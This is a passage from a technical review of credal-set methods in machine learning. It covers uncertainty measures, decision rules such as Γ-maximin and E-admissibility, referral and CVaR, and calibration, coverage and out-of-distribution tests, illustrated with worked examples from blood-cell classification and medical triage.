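Computing maximum mean imprecision directly also requires checking 2^K events. Chau and colleagues offer an upper bound, 1 minus the sum of the classes' lower probabilities, that needs only one pass through the classes. For the blood cell, the bound is 1 − 0.7 = 0.3, which is the exact value. But it can be far too high. For the set of all distributions that give no type a probability above 0.5, the bound is 1, the same as for the vacuous set, while the exact value is 0.5. In their tests with 7 and 10 classes, maximum mean imprecision identified unreliable predictions almost exactly as well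 as the Hartley measure. With 100 classes, the bound still outperformed the entropy difference.

The 2026 paper *Quantification of Credal Uncertainty* proposes measures based on distance, defining the epistemic uncertainty of a set as half the largest distance between any two of its members. In the main version, the distance between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to the same event. The second and third networks' predictions for the blood cell differ by 0.3 on type B, and no two members of the box are farther apart, so the epistemic uncertainty is 0.15.

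The paper defines aleatoric and total uncertainty separately, without subtraction. The aleatoric uncertainty of a single distribution is its distance from the nearest corner of the triangle, which equals the error rate of the best guess. Across the box, it ranges from 0.4 to 0.6. Total uncertainty, here 0.6, is 1 minus the highest lower probability of any class.

With this distance, the epistemic uncertainty is exactly half the maximum mean imprecision, so the two rank inputs identically. The advance is a faster way to compute it. The largest distance always occurs between two extreme points, so for the hull of ten predictions the program only has to compare 45 pairs, however many events there are. The shortcut helps less with a box, which can have far more corners than the ensemble has networks. Users can also choose a distance that treats some classes as closer than others, so that disagreement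 between neighbouring stages of a disease counts for less than disagreement between distant ones.

The paper compared how well the epistemic measures work for deciding which predictions to decline, using 59 data sets with at most ten classes. The score is the accuracy, in percent, averaged over all rates of declining.

| Measure | Score | Time per data set |
|---|---|---|
| Generalized Hartley | 87.1 | 8.7 seconds |
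| Half the largest distance | 86.8 | 0.004 seconds |
| Entropy difference | 79.5 | 9.3 seconds |

On five data sets with more classes, for which there are no Hartley results, the distance-based measure scored 89.8 and the entropy difference 84.5. However, a single badly calibrated network can create the largest distance by itself.

These measures are easy to compute for some credal sets. *Beyond Prediction-Set Size* (Chau, Zargarbashi and colleagues, 2026) studies sets from conformal prediction, which gives each label a p-value by comparing it with held-out examples. The paper raises the largest p-value to 1 and defines the upper probability of an event as the largest p-value among its labels. If the sorted values are 1, 0.4 and 0.1, only three groups have nonzero weight: the top label (0.6), the top two (0.3) and all three (0.1). The Hartley measure is then 0.3 × 1 + 0.1 × 1.58 = 0.46 bits,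 and maximum mean imprecision is the second-largest p-value, 0.4. Both can be computed in one pass through the sorted list. But the p-values reflect randomness as well as lack of knowledge, so the paper interprets the results as total uncertainty.

### Sets and distributions from the same predictions

Wang and colleagues compared sets with distributions by turning the same predictions into a box and into a distribution that gives every prediction equal weight. They took the predicted label from the average in both cases, so accuracy was the same.

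They used six model families: one type of Bayesian neural network, networks that randomly switch off some of their units (Monte Carlo dropout), deep ensembles, and three cheaper kinds of ensemble. Each input had between four and ten predictions, and they trained every model ten times. For the box, they computed the entropy difference, the Hartley measure and maximum mean imprecision. For the distribution, they used three other measures:

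- Mutual information is the entropy of the average prediction minus the average entropy of the predictions.
- Label-wise variance adds up, over the classes, how much the predicted probabilities vary.
- Wasserstein distance, in this setting, measures how far the predictions lie from the single distribution that is closest to them overall.

The main results cover eight benchmarks on CIFAR-10 and on images of ships and lymph-node tissue. Six more benchmarks, which used images of house numbers or clothing as training data, led to the same conclusions.

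Half of the main benchmarks test whether uncertainty is higher on unfamiliar images than on familiar ones, which is at best indirect evidence that a measure tracks ignorance. The score, also used in the tests of credal Bayesian deep learning, is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). For every possible uncertainty threshold, the curve plots the share of unfamiliar images above it against the share of familiar images above it. The area equals the chance that a random unfamiliar image has higher uncertainty than a random familiar one. Suppose three familiar images have uncertainties of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4, and two unfamiliar ones have 0.3 and 0.5. The unfamiliar image has the higher value in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.83. Because the AUROC depends only on the ranking, it can be used to compare measures with different units.

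| Measure | Ships: other collections | Ships: corrupted images | CIFAR-10: house numbers | CIFAR-10: clothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Box* | | | | |
| Generalized Hartley | 0.886 | 0.856 | 0.830 | 0.880 |
| Maximum mean imprecision | 0.877 | 0.846 | 0.804 | 0.863 |
| Entropy difference | 0.852 | 0.793 | 0.780 | 0.874 |
| *Distribution* | | | | |
| Wasserstein distance | 0.882 | 0.851 | 0.817 | 0.873 |
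| Label-wise variance | 0.866 | 0.830 | 0.769 | 0.847 |
| Mutual information | 0.869 | 0.825 | 0.766 | 0.864 |

The Hartley measure has the highest average in every column. On the corrupted ships and the house numbers, it was significantly better than all five other measures in all six model families. But its lead over the Wasserstein distance is at most 0.013, while the gap between the best and worst measure of the same box ranges from 0.017 to 0.063. Using a credal set with the popular entropy difference gives worse results than using a distribution with the Wasserstein distance, except on the clothing images, where the two are practically tied.

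The other four main benchmarks test selective prediction, where the program declines its least certain cases. The score is again the average accuracy over all rates of declining. On CIFAR-10, the Wasserstein distance and the Hartley measure both scored 0.982, mutual information scored 0.981 and the entropy difference scored 0.976. Scores differed by at most 0.007 on each of the four benchmarks. Accuracy was already high before the program declined anything, and it often declines much the same cases whichever measure it uses. The differences were still consistent enough for the Wasserstein distance to win the most statistical comparisons on all four benchmarks.

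Wang and colleagues conclude that which representation is better depends on the measure, and that claims about either should name the measure, the task, the model and the data. Their experiments support this for boxes, the only kind of credal set they tested. The Hartley measure did best in the main benchmarks, but no data set there had more than ten classes, few enough that the measure is still practical to compute.

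### The top of the scale

All of these measures of epistemic uncertainty reach their maximum at the vacuous set over the listed outcomes. If the listed types are A, B and C, the Hartley measure cannot exceed 1.58 bits, even if the cell is of type D.

If the laboratory adds D to the list, the old vacuous set becomes one face of the new tetrahedron. Its Hartley value is still 1.58 bits, but the maximum is now 2 bits. Maximum mean imprecision stays at 1, its highest possible value, even though the set excludes D. The volume drops from 100% to zero because a face of a tetrahedron is flat. The highest possible score therefore means only that the program cannot choose among the outcomes on its list.

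## Deciding, or declining to decide, with a set

A laboratory can use a measure of width to find the cells with the greatest epistemic uncertainty, but someone still has to act on each prediction. With a single distribution, the usual rule is to choose the act with the lowest expected loss. A credal set gives each act a range of expected losses, and the ranges can overlap. *Truthful Elicitation of Imprecise Forecasts* (2025) describes the result as indecision, because a credal set with more than one member may leave some pairs of acts unranked.

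### Treat or wait

Suppose a classifier puts the probability p that a patient has a disease between 0.1 and 0.4. Treatment has a loss of 20 whether or not the patient has the disease. Waiting has a loss of 100 if the patient has the disease and 0 otherwise, so its expected loss is 100p, which ranges from 10 to 40. The two acts have the same expected loss at p = 0.2, which lies inside the interval.

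The Γ-maximin rule selects the act whose worst expected result over the set is best (Γ is a traditional symbol for a set of distributions). The worst expected loss is 20 for treating and 40 for waiting, so the rule selects treating.

Maximality compares acts in pairs and discards one only if another has a lower expected loss under every distribution in the set. The expected loss of waiting is 10 lower than that of treating at p = 0.1 and 20 higher at p = 0.4, so both acts remain. Credal dominance in the naive credal classifier is the same test, where each act is naming a class. E-admissibility keeps every act that has the lowest expected loss under at least one distribution in the set. Waiting has the lowest expected loss when p is below 0.2, and treating does when p is above 0.2, so again both remain.

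Troffaes (2018) notes in *Decision making under uncertainty using imprecise probabilities* that maximality and E-admissibility always agree when there are only two acts. They can differ when there are three. Suppose a mild treatment costs 15 if the patient is healthy and 55 if not, so its expected cost is 15 + 40p. This is lower than the cost of full treatment at p = 0.1 (19 against 20) and lower than the cost of waiting at p = 0.4 (31 against 40), so neither act beats the mild treatment at every p. The mild treatment is therefore maximal, but it is not E-admissible, because at each p at least one of the other acts has a lower expected cost. The table also includes minimax regret, where an act's regret is its expected cost minus that of the best act under the same distribution.

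| Rule | Keeps an act if | Treat or wait | With the mild treatment added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Γ-maximin | Its worst expected cost is the lowest | Treat | Treat |
| Minimax regret | Its largest regret is the lowest | Treat | Treat |
| E-admissibility | It is cheapest under at least one distribution | Both | Treat or wait |
| Maximality | No other act is cheaper under every distribution | Both | All three |

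Troffaes gives a reason to prefer E-admissibility here. Tossing a coin between treating and waiting has an expected cost of 10 + 50p, which is lower than the mild treatment's throughout the interval. The argument is weaker for a hospital that would never toss the coin. For that reason, Iskandar (2026), in *Value of Information under Imprecise Probabilities*, leaves randomized acts out of health decisions unless an analyst adds them explicitly.

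Γ-maximin can choose an act that is not the best under any distribution in the set. In one of Troffaes's examples, the probability of heads lies between 0.28 and 0.70, and the rule picks a bet that pays 2.35 for certain. For every probability in that range, one of the other bets has a higher expected payoff, but which one depends on the probability. Schervish, Seidenfeld and colleagues note in *Extensions of Expected Utility Theory and Some Limitations of Pairwise Comparisons* that all three decision rules reject an act if another is better under every distribution, and reduce to maximizing expected utility when the set has one member.

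The three rules differ most in what they reveal about ignorance. If the interval widens from [0.1, 0.4] to [0, 1], Γ-maximin still recommends treatment, so a doctor who sees only the recommendation cannot tell which interval produced it. The other two rules permit both acts for either interval, and recommend one when the interval shrinks to one side of 0.2.

### Breaking ties

Maximality and E-admissibility can leave more than one act to choose from. An automatic system that uses either rule, such as an insulin pump that must either treat or wait, therefore needs a further rule for choosing among the remaining acts. When several outcomes share the highest lower probability, Caprio and colleagues pick one at random.

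Random choice can miss a sure gain when decisions come in sequence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of two bets on a coin whose bias is completely unknown. Bet A loses 10 on heads and wins 15 on tails, and bet B does the reverse. Each bet's expected value could be anywhere from −10 to 15, so neither accepting nor refusing it is clearly better. But accepting both wins 5 for certain. A system that decides each bet by a fair random choice refuses both a quarter of the time, and one that applies Γ-maximin to each bet separately always refuses both.

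The philosopher Adam Elga used a case like this to argue that rational degrees of belief must be precise. Some critics replied that certain rules for credal sets forbid refusing both bets, and others replied that refusing both is permissible. In practice, a designer can avoid the problem by choosing a policy for the whole sequence, but this requires knowing that the second bet is coming. Under Γ-maximin, the designer then accepts both bets, because no other policy guarantees more than zero.

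Iskandar recommends fixing the decision rule before seeing any results. Otherwise an analyst who prefers to wait can call treating and waiting incomparable and then wait, while one who prefers to treat can cite the worst case.

### Referring the case to someone else

A system can also decline to decide. Under the most common policy, it accepts a prediction if the top probability reaches a threshold and otherwise passes the case to a human. Raising the threshold lowers coverage, the share of cases the system handles itself, and usually lowers selective risk, the error rate on those cases. *GLiDE* (2026), which presents a fast decision model, distinguishes this kind of deferral from an explicit "I don't know" among the model's possible answers. An application can use both. The operator can change the threshold at any time, whereas the model learns from its training examples when to answer "I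 don't know".

Regret is a better guide than the width of a credal set when deciding whether to refer a case. Width is the obvious criterion, but it does not show whether the best act depends on the missing knowledge. If p lies in [0.4, 0.9], the interval is wide, yet treatment is best throughout. If p lies in [0.18, 0.22], the interval is narrow and the best act is unclear, but a wrong choice raises the expected loss by at most 2. The largest regret from treating is 0 in the first case, 2 in the second, and 10 for the original interval.

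*Epistemic Reject Option Prediction* (2025) develops this idea for Bayesian predictors, which decline to predict when their expected regret relative to a predictor with the true parameters is too high. *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* (2026) proposes judging uncertainty estimates by how well they identify actual regret. Neither approach refers a case merely because the outcome is random. If the system has established that a patient has exactly a 50% chance of the disease, its regret is zero, but a confidence threshold of 0.9 would refer the patient. Which policy is better depends on whether the doctor can get information that is unavailable to the system, such as the result of another test.

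Referral also has a cost, so the designer can treat it as one more act. Suppose a perfect test reveals whether the patient has the disease. The doctor then treats only the patients who have it, at an expected cost of 20p. Before its fee, the test saves 8 at p = 0.1, 16 at p = 0.2 and 12 at p = 0.4. It is worth using under every distribution if the fee is below 8, and under none if the fee is above 16. Under Γ-maximin, the worst-case cost is 20 without the test and 8 with it, so the test is worth a fee of up to 12. Iskandar advises reporting both the range and the value under the chosen rule, and shows that the value under Γ-maximin can exceed the whole range.

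Human experts make mistakes, which makes referral less valuable. *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention for Imbalanced High-Stakes Decision Support* (2026) derives break-even thresholds for referral from the cost of a review and the expert's error rate. If a specialist misses one in ten patients with the disease and raises no false alarms, the expected cost after referral is 28p plus the fee. Γ-maximin now selects referral only if the fee is at most 8.8. At a fee of 5, referral has a lower expected cost than either treating or waiting under every distribution, so all three rules select it. At a fee of 10, Γ-maximin selects treatment, while the other two rules permit all three acts. Under those two rules, the option to refer does not settle the decision, because the system still needs a rule for when to use it.

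More information can widen a credal set, an effect called dilation. In an example from the philosopher Roger White, someone takes a statement you know nothing about and writes whichever is true, the statement or its negation, on the heads side of a fair coin and the other on the tails side. Paint hides which side is heads. Before the toss, the probability of heads is exactly 1/2, so a bet that wins 15 on heads and loses 10 on tails has an expected value of 2.5. The coin then lands with the statement facing up, which means it landed heads only if the statement is true. The probability of heads is now anywhere from 0 to 1, and Γ-maximin refuses the bet it would have accepted before the toss. It would also refuse if the negation had landed facing up, so a system with this rule might do better if it didn't look at the coin before betting.

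### What caution costs

Γ-maximin depends only on the most pessimistic member of the set. Suppose treatment carries a loss of 20 and untreated disease a loss of 100. If nine networks put the probability of disease between 0.02 and 0.10 and a tenth puts it at 0.25, the rule recommends treatment, because the worst expected loss from waiting is 25. If the true probability for such patients is 0.05, waiting has an expected loss of only 5, so each treatment adds an unnecessary loss of 15 on average. Adding networks can widen the set but never narrow it, so a larger ensemble can lead to more patients being treated on the same evidence.

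Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, tested a simulated agent that maximizes its worst-case expected reward over a set of hypotheses. The agent repeatedly chose between two levers. One gave a reward of 1 with probability 0.7, the other with probability 0.3. In risky worlds, the better lever also had some chance of causing a loss of 1,000. When 99% of worlds were risky, the catastrophe rate was 0.04 for this agent and 0.65 for a Bayesian agent whose prior gave risky worlds a probability of only 1%. A Bayesian agent with the correct prior did exactly as well as the worst-case agent.

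When 99% of worlds were safe, the worst-case agent had no catastrophes, while a Bayesian with the correct prior had them at a rate of 0.015. But the worst-case agent's median regret was 39.6, compared with 0.4 for the Bayesian. The levers differ by 0.4 per pull, so this is equivalent to pulling the worse lever 99 times instead of once. The experiment therefore supports worst-case rules for designers who distrust their priors and face severe losses, and gives other designers a reason to avoid them.

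### Minimizing the worst losses

All these rules still average over outcomes within each distribution. If doctors know that p is exactly 0.1, waiting has an expected loss of 10, and they wait under every rule. One patient in ten then suffers a loss of 100. A hospital might want to avoid such outcomes even when the average loss is acceptable.

Conditional value-at-risk, or CVaR, measures this kind of risk. At level τ, it is the average of the worst fraction τ of losses. If the two largest losses among 20 patients are 60 and 100, the CVaR at τ = 0.1 is 80. If p is known to be 0.1, the worst tenth of outcomes from waiting all have a loss of 100, so the CVaR is 100 for waiting and 20 for treating. Unlike a credal set, which guards against wrong probabilities, CVaR guards against rare bad outcomes when the probabilities are right.

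*Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making* combines the two. Its decision rule starts from a standard formula for the CVaR of a loss L,

CVaR = the minimum over v of { v + (1/τ) × expected value of max(L − v, 0) }.

The number v is a threshold, and only the excess, the part of a loss above v, counts. At the minimizing v, roughly a share τ of losses exceed the threshold. For a fixed v, the rule finds each act's largest expected excess over the distributions in the credal set and chooses the act for which this value is smallest. This is Γ-maximin applied to the excess instead of the whole loss. The program tries 100 values of v on held-out data and keeps the one with the lowest CVaR. The rule reduces to ordinary CVaR minimization when the credal set is a single point and to ordinary Γ-maximin when τ = 1.

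The act can be a prediction, with the negative logarithm of the correct label's probability as the loss. Suppose the true distribution over two classes is known to be (0.8, 0.2) and v is 0.5. The rule then reports (0.61, 0.39). Lowering the first probability to 0.61 raises the loss on that class only to 0.5, which does not count, and reduces the loss if the second class occurs. The rule chooses the reported numbers to limit the loss that counts, so they are not estimates of the class probabilities.

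Löhr and colleagues tested the rule on microscope images of tissue with five levels of corruption, using credal sets from local relative likelihood. They compared it with networks that minimize CVaR during training, and with the credal wrapper combined with the same rule. For values of τ from 0.01 to 0.2, their method's CVaR was equal to or lower than that of the alternatives at every level of corruption, and its advantage grew as corruption increased. Its average loss was slightly higher on clean and lightly corrupted images and lower on heavily corrupted ones. Results on images of blood cells were similar.

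The size of this advantage depends on how the experiment scores mistakes. A network that gives the correct label a probability of 0.001 has a logarithmic loss of 6.9, while one that gives each of ten classes a probability of 0.1 always has a loss of 2.3. Vague predictions therefore do well on CVaR. When Löhr and colleagues enlarged the credal sets towards the vacuous set, the predictions approached this uniform prediction, with a good CVaR and a poor average loss. Under the Brier score, which never exceeds 2, heavier corruption did not produce such a large gap between their method and the others.

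In a simulated triage task, a program sends each patient home, treats them for flu or admits them to intensive care. Sending home a patient with sepsis carries a loss of 20, admitting a healthy one to intensive care carries a loss of 8, and the right action carries a loss of at most 2. Some patients with sepsis have unusual symptoms, and the training data include only about 6 of 120 such cases. Choosing the action with the lowest expected loss under a single network's prediction gave a CVaR (the average loss in the worst cases) of 10.2 and an average loss of 1.63. The credal method reduced the CVaR to 6.7 and raised the average loss to 1.97.

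The same rule also reduced the CVaR when applied to the single prediction or to the credal wrapper's sets, but at about three times the average cost, because it sent nearly every patient to intensive care. A cautious rule therefore keeps the average cost low only if the sets are wide for the right patients. With 30 unusual sepsis cases in the training data instead of 6, the credal wrapper did slightly better than the new method, with a CVaR of 6.36 against 6.49.

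### The shortcut

In the last experiment, a program uses a fixed set of past observations to plan a car's route across a grid. Each step subtracts 1 from the reward, reaching the goal adds 40, and a crash subtracts 8 and ends the drive. The shortcut takes 8 steps and crosses three hazard cells, each with a crash probability of 0.1, so about 27% of drives on it end in a crash (1 − 0.9³). The detour takes 26 steps and is safe. The shortcut has the higher expected reward, 20.4 against 14.

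Löhr and colleagues compared three agents. The first used observed crash frequencies as point estimates and maximized expected reward. It nearly always took the shortcut through the hazard. The second used the same point estimates but minimized CVaR at τ = 0.1. It took the shortcut until the data contained a crash, because an observed crash frequency of zero left no bad outcomes to avoid. The third applied the CVaR rule to credal sets. It took the detour and never crashed, however many observations it had.

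The credal agent's caution comes from relative likelihood. After k passes through a cell without a crash, a crash probability of p has a relative likelihood of (1 − p)^k, because the best-fitting value, p = 0, gives those data a likelihood of 1. The upper crash probability, the highest p that still reaches the threshold α, is therefore

1 − α^(1/k).

With α = 0.1, the worst-case crash probability for one cell is 0.90 after one safe pass and 0.21 after ten. For a route through three such cells, with ten safe passes through each, it is 1 − 0.1^(3/10), or 0.50. At that probability, the worst tenth of drives would all be crashes, so the agent takes the detour.

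The detour is attractive only because the agent has plenty of data about it. The experiment set α to 0.15 and provided 1,000 safe observations of every ordinary cell, which still leaves a worst-case crash probability of 0.046 over the whole detour. With far fewer observations, the detour would look dangerous too. By the same formula, the agent would be slow to accept a shortcut that was in fact safe. After 50 safe passes through each of the three hazard cells, the worst-case crash probability would still be 0.11, so every drive in the worst tenth could be a crash.

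Both CVaR agents avoid the shortcut once the data contain enough crashes, so the credal set makes a difference only while evidence about the hazard is scarce. Even then, the agent's model included the hazard cells and the crash outcome from the start, with a crash probability to estimate for every cell, so the agent does not have to discover a new kind of danger. The upper probability of 0.21 after ten safe passes reflects caution about a known possibility that has not yet occurred.

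## Testing a credal predictor on familiar and unfamiliar data

A cautious decision rule protects its user only if the credal set contains the true distribution or one close to it. Testers can estimate how often this is true on familiar data, meaning new inputs from the same source as the training data. Unfamiliar data may have no true distribution over the listed labels, so researchers usually check only whether the credal sets get wider.

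### When many people label the same item

In most test data, each item has a single label, which does not reveal the item's true distribution. If a technician labels a cell A, cells like it might be As 60% or 99% of the time. Suppose the laboratory asks 100 technicians to label the same cell, and 52 choose A, 33 choose B and 15 choose C. A tester can treat (0.52, 0.33, 0.15) as the true distribution. It lies in the box around the three networks' predictions, which has intervals [0.4, 0.6], [0.2, 0.5] and [0.1, 0.3], so the cell counts as covered. Coverage is the share of test items whose true distribution lies in the predicted set.

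The vacuous set always has perfect coverage, so a tester also needs a measure of size. *Credal Prediction based on Relative Likelihood* defines efficiency as 1 minus the average width of the class intervals. The widths in the example are 0.2, 0.3 and 0.2, so the efficiency is about 0.77. Efficiency ranges from 0 for the vacuous set to 1 for a single distribution. One predictor is clearly better than another only if it is better on coverage or efficiency and at least as good on the other.

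Löhr and colleagues compared credal predictors on three datasets with many labels per item. In ChaosNLI, 100 people judged whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. CIFAR-10H contains about 51 human labels for each of the 10,000 test images in CIFAR-10. QualityMRI contains radiologists' quality ratings for 310 scans, reduced to two classes. The networks were trained on single labels, without access to the share of votes each label received.

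Vote shares only approximate the true label probabilities. If a label's true probability for an image is 0.9, the share of 51 voters who choose it will typically be off by about 0.04. That is more than the average width of the credal wrapper's intervals on CIFAR-10, so a set can miss the vote shares by chance alone. Voters can also make the same mistake as one another, so the share who label a small, blurry picture a cat may differ from how often such pictures really show one.

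### Coverage against width

The table gives averages over three runs with 20 networks per ensemble. For relative likelihood, a lower threshold α admits more networks.

| Method | Sentence pairs: coverage | Efficiency | CIFAR-10: coverage | Efficiency | Scans: coverage | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relative likelihood, α = 0.2 | 0.851 | 0.312 | 0.754 | 0.766 | 0.796 | 0.261 |
| Relative likelihood, α = 0.8 | 0.410 | 0.631 | 0.581 | 0.894 | 0.613 | 0.417 |
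| Relative likelihood, α = 1.0 | 0.246 | 0.757 | 0.498 | 0.950 | 0.500 | 0.526 |
| Credal wrapper (box) | 0.453 | 0.607 | 0.450 | 0.963 | 0.355 | 0.608 |
| Convex hull of an ordinary ensemble | 0.298 | 0.607 | 0.000 | 0.963 | 0.329 | 0.611 |
| Credal Bayesian networks | 0.195 | 0.648 | 0.331 | 0.871 | 0.780 | 0.184 |
| Credal deep ensembles | 0.001 | 0.978 | 0.094 | 0.999 | 0.188 | 0.792 |

High coverage requires wide intervals. To cover 85% of the sentence pairs, the relative-likelihood method needs intervals with an average width of 0.69, which rule out little. The method's main advantage is that the user can choose the trade-off between coverage and efficiency. The wrapper offers only one such trade-off, and on the sentence pairs its result is about as good as relative likelihood's at a similar width. The credal Bayesian networks did worse on the sentence pairs than relative likelihood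 with α = 0.9, which had both higher coverage (0.294) and higher efficiency (0.716). On the scans, the networks' coverage was high but varied greatly between runs, with a standard deviation of 0.31.

Credal deep ensembles, whose intervals shrink almost to a point during training, would rank as the best method in the table on efficiency alone. They have the highest efficiency in every column, but also the lowest or nearly the lowest coverage.

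On CIFAR-10, the box and the hull have the same average width, but the box covers 45% of the images and the hull covers none. This is partly because a mixture has to match the vote shares for all ten classes at once. But with 51 votes and ten classes, nearly every image has some class that nobody chose, and a network gives every class at least a tiny positive probability. Strictly, neither kind of set can contain the vote shares for such an image. The box's 45% probably depends on how the program rounds very small numbers, so the CIFAR-10 figures are more useful for comparing boxes with other boxes than with hulls.

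At α = 0.2, which would correspond to about 93% confidence for a single unknown probability, the actual coverage ranged from 75% to 85%.

### Testing with one label per item

Few laboratories can have 100 technicians label every cell. With one label per cell, a tester can still compare predicted probabilities with observed frequencies. A classifier is calibrated if, among all cells for which it predicts (0.6, 0.3, 0.1), 60% are As, 30% are Bs and 10% are Cs. Mortier, Bengs and colleagues (2023) extended this idea to sets of classifiers in *On the Calibration of Probabilistic Classifier Sets*. They call a set calibrated if at least one mixture of its members is calibrated. Their test has four steps.

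1. The tester chooses a measure of calibration error. A common one groups the predictions by the probability of the top class. If that probability averages 0.8 in a group but only 70% of the predictions are right, the group's error is 0.1. The overall error is the average over all groups, weighted by size.
2. The program searches for the mixture with the smallest error on held-out cells, using the same weights for every cell.
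3. The program estimates how much error chance alone would produce. It picks a mixture at random, resamples the held-out cells, and replaces their labels with artificial ones drawn from the mixture's own predictions. The mixture is now calibrated by construction, so any remaining error comes from the limited number of cells. The program repeats this 100 times.
4. The program rejects the set if the error from step 2 is larger than, say, 95% of the errors from step 3.

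Mortier and colleagues applied the test to six data sets of photographs, plants, bacteria and proteins. They used two network designs for each of the four image collections and one for each of the other two data sets, which makes ten combinations. Each ensemble had ten members. The dropout networks produced their ten predictions by randomly switching off units in the last layer. The dropout rate is the share of units switched off. The table shows how many of the ten combinations the test rejected, first when only the top class's probability had to match the frequencies and then when every class's probability had to.

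| | Top class only | Each class |
|---|---|---|
| Single network | 9 | 9 |
| Dropout, rate 0.1 | 6 | 10 |
| Dropout, rate 0.6 | 2 | 9 |
| Deep ensemble | 1 | 6 |

Deep ensembles did best, but they still failed the stricter version more often than not. Passing is also a poor guide to how useful the predictions are. On CIFAR-10, a dropout network with rate 0.6 passed the weaker version with an accuracy of 30%, while the single network of the same design failed it with an accuracy of 78%. A deep ensemble of that design also passed, but only with unequal weights. Its plain average had a calibration error of 0.168 and an accuracy of 83%, while the mixture that passed had an error of 0.015 and an accuracy of 76%. Someone who uses the plain average gets no benefit from that mixture's calibration.

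### Different mixtures for different inputs

Using the same weights for every input can make the test too strict. Suppose one network predicts the true distribution for large cells and another does so for small cells. The credal set then contains the true distribution for every cell, but no fixed mixture of the two networks matches it for both sizes. In *A Calibration Test for Evaluating Set-Based Epistemic Uncertainty Representations*, Jürgens, Mortier and colleagues (2025) therefore let the weights depend on the input.

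They train another network that takes an input and returns the weights. Its training loss adds the calibration error to a standard measure of predictive accuracy, such as the Brier score. Without the accuracy term, the network could settle on a calibrated but uninformative mixture. The program then applies the mixture to separate test data and generates artificial labels from its predictions, as in the earlier test. If it chose and tested the weights on the same cells, it could fit chance patterns, which would make the calibration error look too small.

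In simulations with a known truth, the new test's false rejection rate was usually close to the chosen level, whereas the earlier test was mostly too lenient. Jürgens and colleagues also tested deep ensembles and dropout networks on real images from CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes, using two network designs and two measures of calibration error. The learned mixture and the plain average got the same verdict in all 24 comparisons; both were rejected in 12 and passed in 12. Either the sets contained little that was better calibrated than their average, or the extra network failed to find it.

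The choice of error measure mattered much more. For one deep ensemble on CIFAR-100, the p-value was 1.00 with a measure based on the Kullback–Leibler divergence and 0.00 with one based on squared differences. Jürgens and colleagues suggest that the first measure gives more favourable results because it resembles the loss used to train the networks. A report that a set "passed a calibration test" therefore means little unless it names the measure.

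### Why a failure counts for more than a pass

If a credal set contains the true distribution for every input, then some mixture of its members, with weights that may vary with the input, equals the true distribution everywhere. That mixture is calibrated because true probabilities are calibrated. For example, 60% of the cells with a true probability of 0.6 of being As are As. So if no such mixture is calibrated, the set doesn't contain the true distribution for at least some inputs.

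A statistical rejection is slightly weaker than this logical argument because the program checks the mixture that the extra network found, and a better one may exist. For this reason, Jürgens and colleagues saw more false rejections than intended in some simulations. A rejection from the test with fixed weights is weaker still, because it could mean that the best weights differ between inputs.

Passing this test does not show that a credal set contains the true distribution. Suppose the three cell types are equally common and a classifier returns (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) for every cell. It passes because it is perfectly calibrated, as a third of the cells are of each type. Yet a technician with a microscope might identify every cell with certainty. The true distributions would then all be at the corners of the triangle, and the classifier's credal set, a single point at the centre, would be far too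 narrow. The vacuous set also passes, since it contains every distribution, but it is too wide to be useful.

### Conformal credal sets

Calibration tests evaluate a set after it is built, whereas conformal prediction adjusts the set's size to reach a given coverage. Alireza Javanmardi and others applied this to credal sets in 2024.

Suppose the laboratory has 99 held-out cells, each labelled by many technicians, and wants 90% coverage. For each cell, the program measures the distance between the network's prediction and the technicians' vote shares, for instance the largest difference between the probabilities they give to the same event. It sorts the 99 distances and takes the 90th smallest as its threshold. If the threshold is 0.2, the credal set for a new cell contains every distribution within 0.2 of the network's prediction.

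If the new cell comes from the same source as the held-out ones, its distance is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. It has a 90% chance of falling in the first 90 places, where the set is certain to contain the cell's distribution, so the set contains the distribution with a probability of at least 90%. This guarantee holds however bad the network is, because larger errors on the held-out cells raise the threshold. Neither ensembles nor relative likelihood offers such a guarantee, and *Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making* leaves open whether its local method could.

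The guarantee is an average over inputs. If 80% of cells are easy and the sets cover all of them, the sets can miss half of the hard cells and still reach 90%. In the simple version above, every set has the same radius, so its size does not distinguish familiar cells from unfamiliar ones. Dividing each distance by an estimate of the cell's difficulty lets the size vary, and the same ranking argument applies to the rescaled distances.

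Löhr and colleagues left the method out of their comparison because the held-out cells also need label distributions. Ordinary conformal prediction needs only one label per cell. It returns a list, such as {A, B}, that is guaranteed to contain the correct label at least 90% of the time, but it does not give the probability of A.

Most importantly, the new data must resemble the old. The held-out cells and the new one must be exchangeable, meaning that shuffling their order would not change the probability of the data. A new stain breaks this condition. If the network's errors exceed 0.2 for 60% of the newly stained cells, coverage falls to 40%. The threshold stays at 0.2, and the program cannot detect the drop without new labels.

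### Inputs from another source

Researchers usually test credal predictors on unfamiliar data by mixing test images from the training dataset with images from other datasets and ranking them all by uncertainty. The score is the AUROC, the chance that a random unfamiliar image ranks as more uncertain than a random familiar one. In a comparison published in October 2026, Löhr and colleagues trained networks of the same design on CIFAR-10 and measured uncertainty by the entropy difference, the gap between the highest and lowest entropy in the credal set.

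| Method | CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet | House numbers | Places |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decalibration | 0.859 | 0.857 | 0.911 | 0.871 |
| Credal Bayesian networks | 0.867 | 0.866 | 0.892 | 0.872 |
| Relative-likelihood ensemble | 0.913 | 0.908 | 0.969 | 0.917 |
| CreDRO | 0.918 | 0.911 | 0.972 | 0.920 |
| Credal wrapper | 0.918 | 0.912 | 0.971 | 0.920 |
| Local relative likelihood | 0.931 | 0.929 | 0.980 | 0.941 |

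The local method, which widens the set when few training examples resemble the input, came first on every collection. It also came first when Löhr and colleagues used the average interval width instead of the entropy difference. Its lead was modest, though. On CIFAR-100, it ranked about one pair in 14 in the wrong order, compared with about one in 12 for the wrapper.

The results were very different on medical images. Löhr and colleagues trained networks on images of blood cells and tested them on other kinds of medical image. Guessing would give a score of 0.5.

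| Method | Colon tissue | Kidney cells | Skin | Retina | Breast ultrasound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credal Bayesian networks | 0.744 | 0.009 | 0.788 | 0.337 | 0.001 |
| Credal wrapper | 0.773 | 0.440 | 0.637 | 0.067 | 0.025 |
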